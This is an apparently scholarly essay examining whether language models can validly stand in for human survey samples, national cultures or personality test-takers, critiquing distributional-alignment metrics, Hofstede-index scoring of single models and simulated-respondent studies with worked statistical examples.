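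The second question has to come in a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model's first answer is part of the text it is continuing, so it may well repeat itself. Someone who sees a model as a source of respondents could welcome this, since each conversation would then resemble a person with a settled view. Asking a related question in the same conversation can test whether it does. Suppose that 60 percent of citizens support a carbon tax, and that the same citizens support closing coal plants. If conversations are like citizens, 60 percent of them should contain two yeses and 40 percent two noes. If the model instead draws each answer independently, 48 percent will contain one of each, even though the totals for both questions match the citizens' exactly. To stand in for a sample of people, a model also has to reproduce which answers go together.

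### Comparing a model's probabilities with a country's answers

Many studies compare only the totals. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model from the AI company Anthropic gave to the answer options with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them:

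similarity = average over questions of (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions)

With base-2 logarithms, this distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, though, the model was far more one-sided than people were. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose the economy.

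In the invented country, the model that says yes 60 percent of the time would score a perfect 1. A citizen who always says yes would score 0.51, and one who always says no would score 0.37. Every citizen would seem less representative than the inconsistent model, because the formula compares variation within one respondent's answers with variation between citizens.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged in footnotes that a national average hides disagreement within a country, and that the surveys have limited validity when the respondent is a language model. Their measure describes the mix of answers that many users of a model would receive if the model picks its answers at random, but it doesn't show that the model contains a country's range of opinion. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, also compares models' probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer.

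The probabilities a model assigns to survey answers may have little to do with the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All of the models showed a bias toward the option labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to remove such effects, models without instruction training split their answers almost evenly on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

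A model that splits its answers evenly on every question will seem aligned with any group that is divided. On a yes-or-no question, it is closer to a group split 55 to 45 than to one split 90 to 10, whichever answer each group favors. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in several surveys, including those behind GlobalOpinionQA, that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it.

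Researchers now call a match between a model's distribution of answers and a group's "distributional alignment". *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) shows that the result depends on which distribution is taken from the model. It compared the probabilities that determine a model's answer with the percentages the model writes when asked how a group's answers are distributed. Over 66 countries and regions, the average alignment scores for three models were 0.84 to 0.88 for the written percentages and 0.77 to 0.80 for the probabilities. The probabilities scored lower because they were too concentrated on one or two options. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37 percent of questions, so written percentages can score well while favouring an answer that the model would not give.

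The problem with evenly divided groups remains. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 places, to the percentages the model OLMo-3.1 wrote, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' survey answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes earlier evidence that models describe groups better than they simulate them. A model that estimates that 60 percent of a country would answer "yes" is acting as an informant about that country. It needs knowledge of the population but doesn't need to resemble it, just as a pollster can know that voters are split without being undecided. Its estimate can be checked against a survey like any other forecast.

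### Simulated survey respondents

Argyle and colleagues went beyond a single distribution. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey, giving details such as race, age, party and church attendance. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, would complete a sentence about that person's vote with each candidate's name. The overall estimate is

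P(vote) = sum over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model supplies the first factor and the real survey the second, which corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a cross-section of voters. GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1 percent of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4 percent among the survey's participants. It gave Donald Trump 43.2 percent in 2016, compared with 47.7 percent in the survey, and 47.2 percent in 2020, compared with 41.2 percent.

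These are good estimates for a model that had no training on the survey's task, but the differences among the simulated voters came from the backstories, which were drawn from real people. A harder test also relied on real people's data. GPT-3 received eleven of a person's answers and supplied a twelfth, and the associations between the eleven and the twelfth were close to those in the human data. Because the eleven answers were real, the test didn't show whether answers that all came from the model would have the same associations.

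The 60 percent problem also arises among people with the same backstory. Suppose that 60 percent of middle-aged Republican churchgoers in Ohio hold some view. A perfect simulation given that backstory would answer yes 60 percent of the time, so the model's inconsistency would again stand in for disagreement among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) states the method's assumption that each simulated respondent is a random draw from the people who match the description. If so, the description should predict simulated answers about as well as it predicts real ones, and the simulated answers should vary in as many different ways as the real ones do.

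Current models often don't behave like random draws. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models answer two questions about vaccines as each of 340 real Americans, ten times per person, with the models' randomness set low. Two of the models gave almost the same answer for a given profile every time. On whether vaccines are safe, all three models chose the middle option for only 0 to 5 percent of the profiles, although 26 percent of the real people had chosen it. One model produced far too many simulated people who agreed strongly, and another produced eight times too many who disagreed.

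Huang and Lee also found that accuracy about individuals and accuracy about the distribution can move in opposite directions, so researchers need to check both. More formal prompts brought Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about federal oversight of vaccines closer to those of the matching individuals, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but made the overall distribution less accurate.

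### The audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether simulated answers fit together the way people's answers do. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each of 37 models answered the whole questionnaire as 100 of these employees, using a profile of each one with details such as age, education and managerial role.

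The simulated employees were too much alike. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to a question was 0.55 times the human figure on work performance and 0.47 times on engagement. The number of people needed to detect a given difference in scores grows with the square of the standard deviation, so anyone who planned a survey using a simulated sample with half the real spread would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

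The simulated respondents' answers were also too coherent. The questionnaire measures how well employees do their own tasks separately from how they contribute to the workplace in other ways, because an employee can be good at one and not the other. By a common statistical test, a third of such pairs of scales overlapped too much to count as distinct in the human data, compared with two thirds in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may turn a profile into one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer every related question accordingly.

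When the researchers repeated 30 of the profiles 20 times, most models answered at least as consistently as people who retake such a questionnaire. Unlike the hypothetical model that answers yes 60 percent of the time, these models gave answers that varied little from run to run, but also too little from one simulated person to another.

The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity to the human data, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the answer shares and correlations in existing data, scored 0.82 without any language model. The copula had the advantage of using the other 163 employees' answers, which the models did not have. Still, a researcher who already has some human answers would gain little by adding a language model.

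Using several models doesn't restore the missing variety. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the 37 models' answers to each profile, the score fell to 0.56, lower than any single model's. This is partly because averaging removes variation between respondents, as it would with human answers. Better evidence is that the models resembled one another about as much as the typical model resembled the employees. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task of listing words by their sounds and found less variety than among people, even when it pooled the models.

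Treating each model as one respondent gives the correct number of units, but the differences among models also depend on the prompt. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which treats 50 models as a sample, the variance between models fell by about 61 percent when the prompt told them to answer as humans would.

The audit covers one small sample, mostly women, from one country during its first COVID-19 lockdown, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere. All 37 models correctly simulated higher scores for managers than for other employees on every main scale, and 36 reproduced the finding that employees with better attitudes to change tend to be more engaged, and more engaged employees tend to perform better. A researcher could reasonably use simulated samples to guess the direction of an effect before running a study. But the pooled simulated data also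 showed significant effects on four of seven similar pathways where the human data showed none, so researchers would still need to test the guess on people.

### Simulations built from interviews

The best results come from giving a model much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys. In the updated version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered General Social Survey questions as each person, without seeing that person's answers to them.

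| Basis for the answers | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible benchmark because people don't always give the same answer twice. The original 2024 version reported that simulations based on interviews were 85 percent as accurate as people's own repeat answers, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites. In the updated results, simulations based on interviews alone reach 87 percent by that measure, and those based on both interviews and surveys reach 92 percent. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75 percent. Interviews improve on that baseline a good deal, but demographic details add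 almost nothing.

The added information also made the simulated sample more like a real one. Compared with simulations based on demographic details, it closed 57 percent of the gap in spread and 60 percent of the gap in how strongly answers were correlated. It didn't help with games played for real money, in which the simulated people remained more rational than the real participants.

In this method, each simulation corresponds to a known person, so researchers can check it against that person's answers. The variety in the sample comes from the interviews. The sample therefore has 1,052 units, and running every simulation ten times would produce 10,520 completed questionnaires without adding any units.

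## National value dimensions scored on one model

Some researchers give a model a survey designed to compare countries and report the result as the model's own culture, for example by stating that its values are closest to those of the United States. The survey's scales come from national averages, which limits what a score can mean for anything other than a nation.

### Scales made from national averages

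The best known of these scales come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who used surveys that IBM ran among its employees around 1970. In a 2013 article, Hofstede explained that the research compared employees in seven occupational categories across 40 national subsidiaries, which kept the employer constant. Hofstede averaged the answers to each question within each country, then ran a factor analysis on the 40 countries, rather than on the thousands of employees, to find questions whose averages rose and fell together.

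Hofstede's study produced four dimensions. Individualism describes a society in which ties between people are loose and people mostly look after themselves and their immediate families. Power distance is how far people with little power expect and accept inequality, uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous situations, and masculinity is how sharply a society separates the roles of men and women. Later versions added long-term orientation and indulgence. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, point out that the original questions came from a staff morale survey rather than a theory, so they may not capture the most important differences between nations.

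The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, later with Christian Welzel, applied much the same procedure to the World Values Survey, which samples adults in more than 100 societies. The analysis produced two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about religion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about trust, happiness and tolerance. Each country's two scores determine its position on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

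The psychologist Shalom Schwartz also analyzed national averages, but built separate models for individuals and cultures. The individual model has ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. The cultural model has seven orientations, including hierarchy, egalitarianism and embeddedness. Schwartz kept the models separate because values can correlate differently across individuals than across countries. For example, people who value authority and wealth highly tend to place little value on humility, but countries with high average ratings for authority and wealth tend to have high average ratings for humility too, presumably because a hierarchy needs people who accept a low place in it.

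### Why the questions go together only across countries

The current version of Hofstede's survey, the *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (VSM; Geert Hofstede BV, 2013), asks people to imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of various features from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The individualism score uses four of these features: time for personal or home life, job security, interesting work, and a job that family and friends respect. A country scores as more individualist if its people care more about personal time than about security, and more about interesting work than about respect.

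Those two preferences need not go together in one person. A parent of small children may want time at home above all and not care whether the work is interesting. Across countries, however, shared conditions such as wealth can strengthen or weaken both preferences together, and personal reasons mostly cancel out in a national average.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation lies between countries. In Hofstede's own data, according to McSweeney, nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in people's answers. If two questions correlated at 0.9 across countries and not at all among people within a country, Robinson's formula would put their correlation across all individuals at 0.042 × 0.9, or about 0.04. A dimension that looked strong in the national averages would be almost absent from the individual answers.

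The national averages can still be dependable. If ρ is the share of variance that lies between countries, then

reliability of an average of n people = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.042, the average of 100 people's answers has a reliability of 0.81, so 81 percent of the variation in such averages reflects real differences between countries. One person's answer has a reliability of only 0.042.

Na and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, tested directly whether patterns found between groups also hold between individuals. They gave people ten tests of social orientation (whether people see themselves as independent or as bound up with others) and ten of cognitive style (whether people attend to separate objects or to the whole scene). The social tests distinguished between groups as the theory predicted, but the correlations among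 them were negligible, so a person who looked independent on one test was hardly more likely than anyone else to look independent on another. The results for the cognitive tests were similar.

A total score can separate two groups fairly well without measuring any single trait of a person. If two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of ten tests that are uncorrelated within the groups, the differences add up to 2, while the standard deviation of the total is only √10, or about 3.2. The groups therefore differ by 0.63 standard deviations on the total.

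A blog post by a cross-cultural psychologist, *Are cultural differences (in psychological processes) reducible to individual differences?* (2012), accepts the correlations but objects to the conclusion. The sample was 235 Americans of lower and middle social class. The classes differed significantly in the predicted direction on only seven of the twenty tests, and in the opposite direction on two. The post argues that the tests were too varied to expect a correlation, and that education and wealth could have produced each class difference by a separate route. This is a serious objection to treating "independence" as a real attribute of groups. Any two tests on which two groups differ will correlate at exactly +1 or −1 across those groups, so comparing only two groups cannot establish a dimension. However, the objection does not make the construct any easier to apply to one person.

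In a larger study, *Culture and personality revisited*, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020) again found negligible correlations among 233 Americans and 433 Japanese, despite the usual differences between the two countries. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart, and found that each person's pattern across the tests was stable. People do have lasting ways of responding, but these vary from person to person, and the cultural dimension does not summarize them.

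### What nationality reveals about a person

Hofstede's estimate that nationality explains 4.2 percent of the variance is within the range of other estimates. McSweeney cites a recalculation of the same data that gave 2 to 4 percent, and a review of cross-national research in which country explained 1.2 percent of the variance in individualism. Smith and Bond report 6 to 26 percent for Schwartz's values, depending on the value. *A New Way to Look at the Data* reports that variability within countries is 9 to 15 times as large as variability between them, so nationality accounts for 6 to 10 percent of the total.

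If scores follow a bell curve, 4.2 percent means that a random person from a country one standard deviation above the average of all countries will outscore a random person from a country one standard deviation below it about 62 percent of the time. If the two countries had the same average, this would happen 50 percent of the time.

Some people ignore this when they make decisions about individuals. McSweeney recounts that the chairman of Daimler-Chrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to a plant in India on the grounds that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together, although most of the plant's workers were Muslim. Hofstede and the researcher Michael Minkov called the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", but McSweeney, following two other critics, accuses Hofstede of using them to describe individuals.

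### The case for national scores

National scores still have some value. Smith and Bond defend them mainly because they predict other facts about nations from independent sources. A meta-analysis they cite found 87 significant national-level effects of individualism, with an average size of 0.46. Results from different surveys are also reasonably consistent. Both of Inglehart's dimensions correlate at an average of 0.66 with Hofstede's individualism and a similar scale of Schwartz's, and a newer measure of collectivism from 56 nations correlates with older ones at 0.70 to 0.89.

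In 2021 Welzel and colleagues defended national scores against the criticism that people in different countries understand the same questions differently. Critics had inferred this because the questions on a scale often correlate differently from country to country. Welzel and colleagues replied that fixed answer scales can also produce these differences. Where almost everyone gives the highest answer, answers have little room to vary, so their correlations shrink even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. In the same year Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues compared national culture to a gravitational field, which pulls people toward a common center without making them alike.

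On this view, a national score describes the surroundings people live in. A person can live in an individualist country, know its customs well and disagree with them. *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"* offers some support for this view, since the values people believed to be normal in their society predicted ways of thinking more reliably than their own values did. The study therefore recommends treating participants as informants about their society as well as examples of it.

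These are good reasons to keep the constructs for nations. They also make the constructs less suitable for a single respondent, because the constructs describe a person's surroundings rather than the person.

Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three scales of the 2013 VSM in 57 countries and found that their scores correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions. The scores that most researchers use as the human benchmark come from older questions. A study that gives a model the 2013 questions and compares the result with the published national scores may therefore be comparing two different measures, whether or not a model can have a score on these dimensions.

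### The rules of Hofstede's survey

Geert Hofstede BV, the company that owns the VSM, limits the survey's use in *Research and VSM* to comparing matched samples from two or more societies. It rules out comparisons of individuals, occupations or organizations, and studies of a single country without a comparison. It tells people who ask about computing their personal scores, "You can, but they do not reveal your culture", because a personal score reflects both the person and the society, with no way to separate the two.

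Matched samples are alike in everything measurable except nationality. Hofstede's article describes a comparison of unmatched samples. Two researchers gave an Arabic version of the survey to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates, and were surprised that the average scores differed from the published ones for the Arab region. The published scores came from 141 IBM employees surveyed around 1970. Hofstede objected that students in 2006 and employees in 1970 differ in much more than nationality, so matching scores would have been more surprising. The comparison among the seven groups of students was more or less valid, since they all attended the same university.

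Hofstede added that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the scores themselves. A score of 60 means little until it is compared with, for example, a score of 30 from a matched sample in another country, surveyed in the same way.

### The index arithmetic for one model

Despite these rules, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the 24 value questions of the VSM to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date. They asked each question five times with different random seeds (starting numbers for the random choice of words) and averaged the answers. The survey also has six questions about the respondent. They recorded the models' gender as "nongender" and their age as "not applicable", and assumed that the models were American when they answered in English.

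The individualism index is

IDV = 35(m<sub>4</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) + 35(m<sub>9</sub> − m<sub>6</sub>) + C

where m<sub>4</sub> is the mean rating of job security, m<sub>1</sub> of personal time, m<sub>9</sub> of a respected job and m<sub>6</sub> of interesting work. Low ratings mean high importance, so the index rises as personal time and interesting work become more important. C is a constant that researchers can choose.

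Suppose a model's means are 2.0 for job security, 1.6 for personal time, 3.0 for a respected job and 1.8 for interesting work. Then IDV = 35 × 0.4 + 35 × 1.2 + C = 56 + C. If the model rates job security one point less important in one of the five runs, the mean for that item rises to 2.2 and the index rises by 7. If it does so in all five runs, the index rises by 35. In a sample of 50 people, one person changing an answer by one point would move the index by only 0.7.

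The multiplier of 35 suits national averages, which differ by fractions of a point, because it spreads those differences over a range of roughly 0 to 100. Applied to a single respondent, the same formula can give scores from −280 to +280 before the constant is added. A model that gives the same answers in every run can only score in steps of 35, so its score could be far from every country's or close to one by chance.

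The constant C causes a different problem. A researcher who surveys bank clerks in two countries can anchor the results to older published scores. If the clerks in the first country score 40 with C at zero, and the published score for that country is 70, the researcher sets C to 30 and adds the same 30 to the other country's score. This works because the clerks are matched. A model has no matched sample, because nobody knows which human employees share its age, education and occupation. Without one, C could take any value, so the model in the example could have the score of almost any country.

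Masoud and colleagues lacked the constants, so they compared rankings, which the constants don't affect. They asked each model to answer as a person from the United States, from China and from an Arab country, then checked whether the three results fell in the same order as the real scores. The simulated respondents are perfectly matched in one respect, since the same model produced all of them. But the comparison tests what the model can reproduce about three regions and no longer assigns the model a culture of its own.

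The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau. With three regions and no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. Averaged over the six dimensions, GPT-4 scored 0.11, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73. Random rankings have an expected score of 0, and their average over six independent dimensions would typically differ from 0 by about 0.26, so GPT-4's score is within the range expected from guessing.

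The paper nonetheless credits GPT-4 with a "unique capability to adapt to cultural nuances", particularly Chinese ones, because it misplaced China on only 33 percent of the dimensions. Ranking the regions at random would misplace any given region about two thirds of the time, and would do as well as GPT-4 did on China about once in ten tries. GPT-4 also misplaced the United States on every dimension.

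In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and plotted their answers among the countries. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told which country to answer for, the later models moved closer to that country's real position for 71 to 81 percent of countries, and stayed as far away or moved further for the rest.

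The map suits models better than Hofstede's index does, because its questions concern topics on which models give advice, such as religion and trust, rather than the features of an ideal job. But a point on the map is still calculated with weights that suit national averages. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the GPT models in Tao's study leaned consistently toward self-expression but varied considerably between traditional and secular values. The position of "GPT" on the map was therefore much better defined on the self-expression dimension than on the traditional-secular one.

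### From a similar score to shared values

A model's score is always nearest to some country's, even if the two are far apart. To conclude that a model that scores like Norway holds Norwegian values, a researcher needs to show that the construct exists in a single model, that the questions measure it there, that the answers are stable, and that the score predicts what the model does.

Hofstede defined individualism as a feature of a society, namely the looseness of ties among its members. A single model has no members and no relatives to look after, so scoring it for individualism is a structure error. Researchers could usefully define and measure a related construct for models, such as how often a model advises users to put their own wishes before their families'. Scores on a national scale of job preferences are not evidence of that construct. Khan and colleagues reworded the VSM questions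 from the second person to the third, with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The new questions are easier for a model to answer, but they elicit opinions about what matters in a job, which are different from preferences about one's own job.

One model can't show whether the questions correlate across models as they do across countries (isomorphism), because that requires data from many models. The index can also hide large differences between models. A model whose two gaps are 0.4 and 1.2 scores 56 before the constant is added, and so does a model whose gaps are 1.6 and 0. The first rates personal time slightly above security and interesting work well above respect, while the second rates one item far above the other in one pair and rates the items in the other pair equally. Across nations, this loss of detail is tolerable if the two gaps usually rise together. Khan and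 colleagues found little sign of such regularity across the six dimensions in models. When they used a few dimensions to predict which cultures a model resembled overall, the results were close to random.

They also tested whether the answers were stable. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and varied only the order of the answer options (ascending or descending) and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the average answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

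A researcher who had listed the options in reverse order could therefore have assigned the model to a different country. Khan and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so the shifts came from the format, not from chance, and averaging more runs in the same format would not remove them. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may be steadier, but anyone who reports a cultural score for one has to show this by varying the format.

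### Whether the score predicts conduct

McSweeney notes that Hofstede's surveys of people contain no observations of behavior, so they can't show that a national culture causes anyone to act in a certain way. Researchers can test the link between national scores and behavior much more easily in models, because they can ask the models for advice.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 for collectivist to 5 for individualist. Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with the average for the user's country on a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. It was 1.85 points more individualist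 on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage, but 0.26 points less individualist on whether to challenge a manager, because the models mostly advised caution.

If these gaps reflect the models' advice, a single individualism score would predict that advice poorly. The models advised users to follow their own wishes in marriage but to defer to authority at work. The same "individualist" model would give a user different kinds of advice about an overbearing father and an overbearing boss.

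The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. On the question about women's careers, India's survey average becomes 2.08, so advice rated 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist. This subtraction assumes that an advice rating of 3 and a survey average of 3 represent the same degree of individualism, which nobody has shown. Differences in advice between users from different countries don't depend on that assumption.

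The same subtraction affects the study's result for Japan. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey average, and Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the models' training data. But Japan also had the most individualist survey average of the ten countries. If a model gave everyone identical advice of middling individualism, the gap would be largest for Nigeria and India, the least individualist countries, and negative for Japan. The advice did shift when users named their country, so stereotypes may play a part, but some of the pattern would appear without them.

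### Models as products of their countries

A defender of national scores could concede that a model isn't a society but argue that it reflects one. Schwartz, whom Smith and Bond quote, holds that culture can't be observed directly but is expressed in beliefs, practices and symbols. Novels and advertisements differ between countries in ways that fit the national scores, and a model that a country's engineers build from that country's writing could be another such cultural product.

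This is the most plausible way to connect a model with a national dimension, and Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tested something like it in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They collected 281 statements from Kialo, a debate website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Four language models then judged which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement related to and in which direction. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, from China, agreed or disagreed with each statement. On all six dimensions, the difference between the two pairs of models followed the difference between American and Chinese people. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them.

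The six matching directions are suggestive, but they were not independent, so the probability of all six matching by chance could be higher than the one in 64 expected from coin tosses. The same statement could count toward several dimensions, and any other difference between the two pairs of models could affect several dimensions at once. For this comparison, the researchers also kept only the statements on which the two pairs differed. If the pairs had agreed on 240 of the 281 statements, the scores would rest on the remaining 41, and the published gap would not show how similar the models were overall.

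The scoring also departs from Hofstede's method. Hofstede grouped questions into a dimension when their national averages rose and fell together, regardless of their apparent topic. In this study, models from the same four families as those under test assigned statements to dimensions by judging their meaning. Human checkers confirmed about 95 percent of the relevance judgments, but when they rated direction and strength from −2 to +2, they differed from one another by 0.5 to 1.2 points on average.

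The larger obstacle is that there were only two models from each country, and two models can differ from two others because of company policy, training method or release date. To attribute the difference to nationality, researchers would need many models from each country, preferably matched in size and age, just as the VSM calls for matched samples of employees.

### Estimating other societies' norms

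Many researchers have the more practical aim of using a model as an informant, and they compare its estimates for different societies with survey results.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) made the comparison on a large scale. In the human data, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors would be in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. The ratings ran from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

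| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies as a share of the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models' high scores in the first column may not reflect knowledge of these particular societies. People nearly everywhere find laughing more suitable at a party than at a funeral, so a model that ignored the society's name and always gave the worldwide average for the scenario could also score highly. Its estimates would be the same for every society, so it could not tell societies apart, which is the ability the other two columns measure.

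The four models did only slightly better than that. For a typical scenario, they were poor at identifying which societies were more permissive, and they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Noise in the survey explains part of the shortfall. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this noise and for unreliability in the models' answers, the correlations across societies rose to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the estimated spread rose to between 47 and 54 percent of the real one. The models were much better on some behaviors than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over kissing.

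The survey respondents were mostly students rather than a representative sample of each society, which might have made the models look worse than they are. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 about university students and comparing its estimates with the students' ratings. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking in the local language helped modestly, but even then none of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same questionnaire in Arabic.

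These results held when the researchers changed the question's wording or the response scale, so the instability that Khan and colleagues found doesn't affect every use of survey questions equally. A conclusion about hundreds of estimates for 90 societies can hold despite a format change that would move a single model from one country's score to another's.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming any society. For three of the four models, the answers were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second to Australia. But when the researchers compared the answers with the norms that people had reported, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90, depending on the model. The usual summary, that the models have American norms, would therefore be misleading, because the answers resembled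 the models' estimates for the United States more than the norms Americans reported.

### Comparing answers one question at a time

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by dropping the dimensions and comparing answers to individual questions. For example, a report could state that a model, when asked whether divorce is justifiable, chose the most common answer in Sweden in 9 of 10 formats. Anyone can check that claim. It needs no constant, doesn't assume that the questions measure a single attribute, and doesn't imply that the model shares other Swedish views.

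Adding up many such comparisons requires some care, because of the pattern in the study of everyday norms. Take two countries, X and Y, and three practices that people may approve or disapprove of on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Practice 1 | Practice 2 | Practice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Country Y | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average of X and Y | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

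The model's answers correlate at 0.94 with X's and at nearly 1 with Y's, mostly because both countries approve of the first practice and disapprove of the third. Subtracting the average for each practice leaves +0.05, −0.05 and 0 for the model, −0.10, +0.10 and 0 for X, and +0.10, −0.10 and 0 for Y. The model's remaining scores correlate at −1 with X's and +1 with Y's, because its answers differ from the average in the opposite direction from X's and the same direction as Y's.

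The remaining differences are small. The model's distance from the average is 0.05, less than half the standard deviation that Khan and colleagues measured between countries. Reversing the answer options could eliminate this difference, so a researcher would have to repeat the questions in several formats and report only the differences that persist.

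## Human trait and ability scales given to a model

The scales in personality and intelligence tests come from differences among people in a population, even though psychologists give the tests to one person at a time and report a score for that person. The individual scores make these tests look better suited to a single model than Hofstede's survey does.

### How a trait emerges from differences among people

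Suppose that a thousand people rate from 1 to 5 how well the statements "I am talkative" and "I am outgoing" describe them. People who give one statement a high rating tend to give the other a high rating too. A psychologist can explain this by assuming that people differ on an unobserved trait, extraversion, that affects both answers. For each item,

X = a + b × trait + error

where X is the person's rating, a is the rating expected of someone with an average level of the trait, b is the item's loading, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait.

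If everyone in a group were equally extraverted, extraversion would have no variance and so could not make test items covary. A factor analysis of that group would find no extraversion factor, even if everyone in it were highly extraverted.

General intelligence comes from the same kind of analysis. People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on puzzles and arithmetic too, and psychologists call the factor behind these correlations g. An IQ score gives a person's position among others of the same age, with the average set at 100. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that such scores have no units and get their meaning from how scores are distributed in a sample. Uher contrasts the weight of apples, which is a property of the apples, with their price, which depends on the market. An IQ score is like a price because it would fall if everyone else improved.

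### Why a factor need not describe one person

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that latent variable analyses of population data explain how people differ but reveal almost nothing about how any one person works. If 70 percent of people at a given level of intelligence answer an item correctly, any one of them might still always get it right or always get it wrong.

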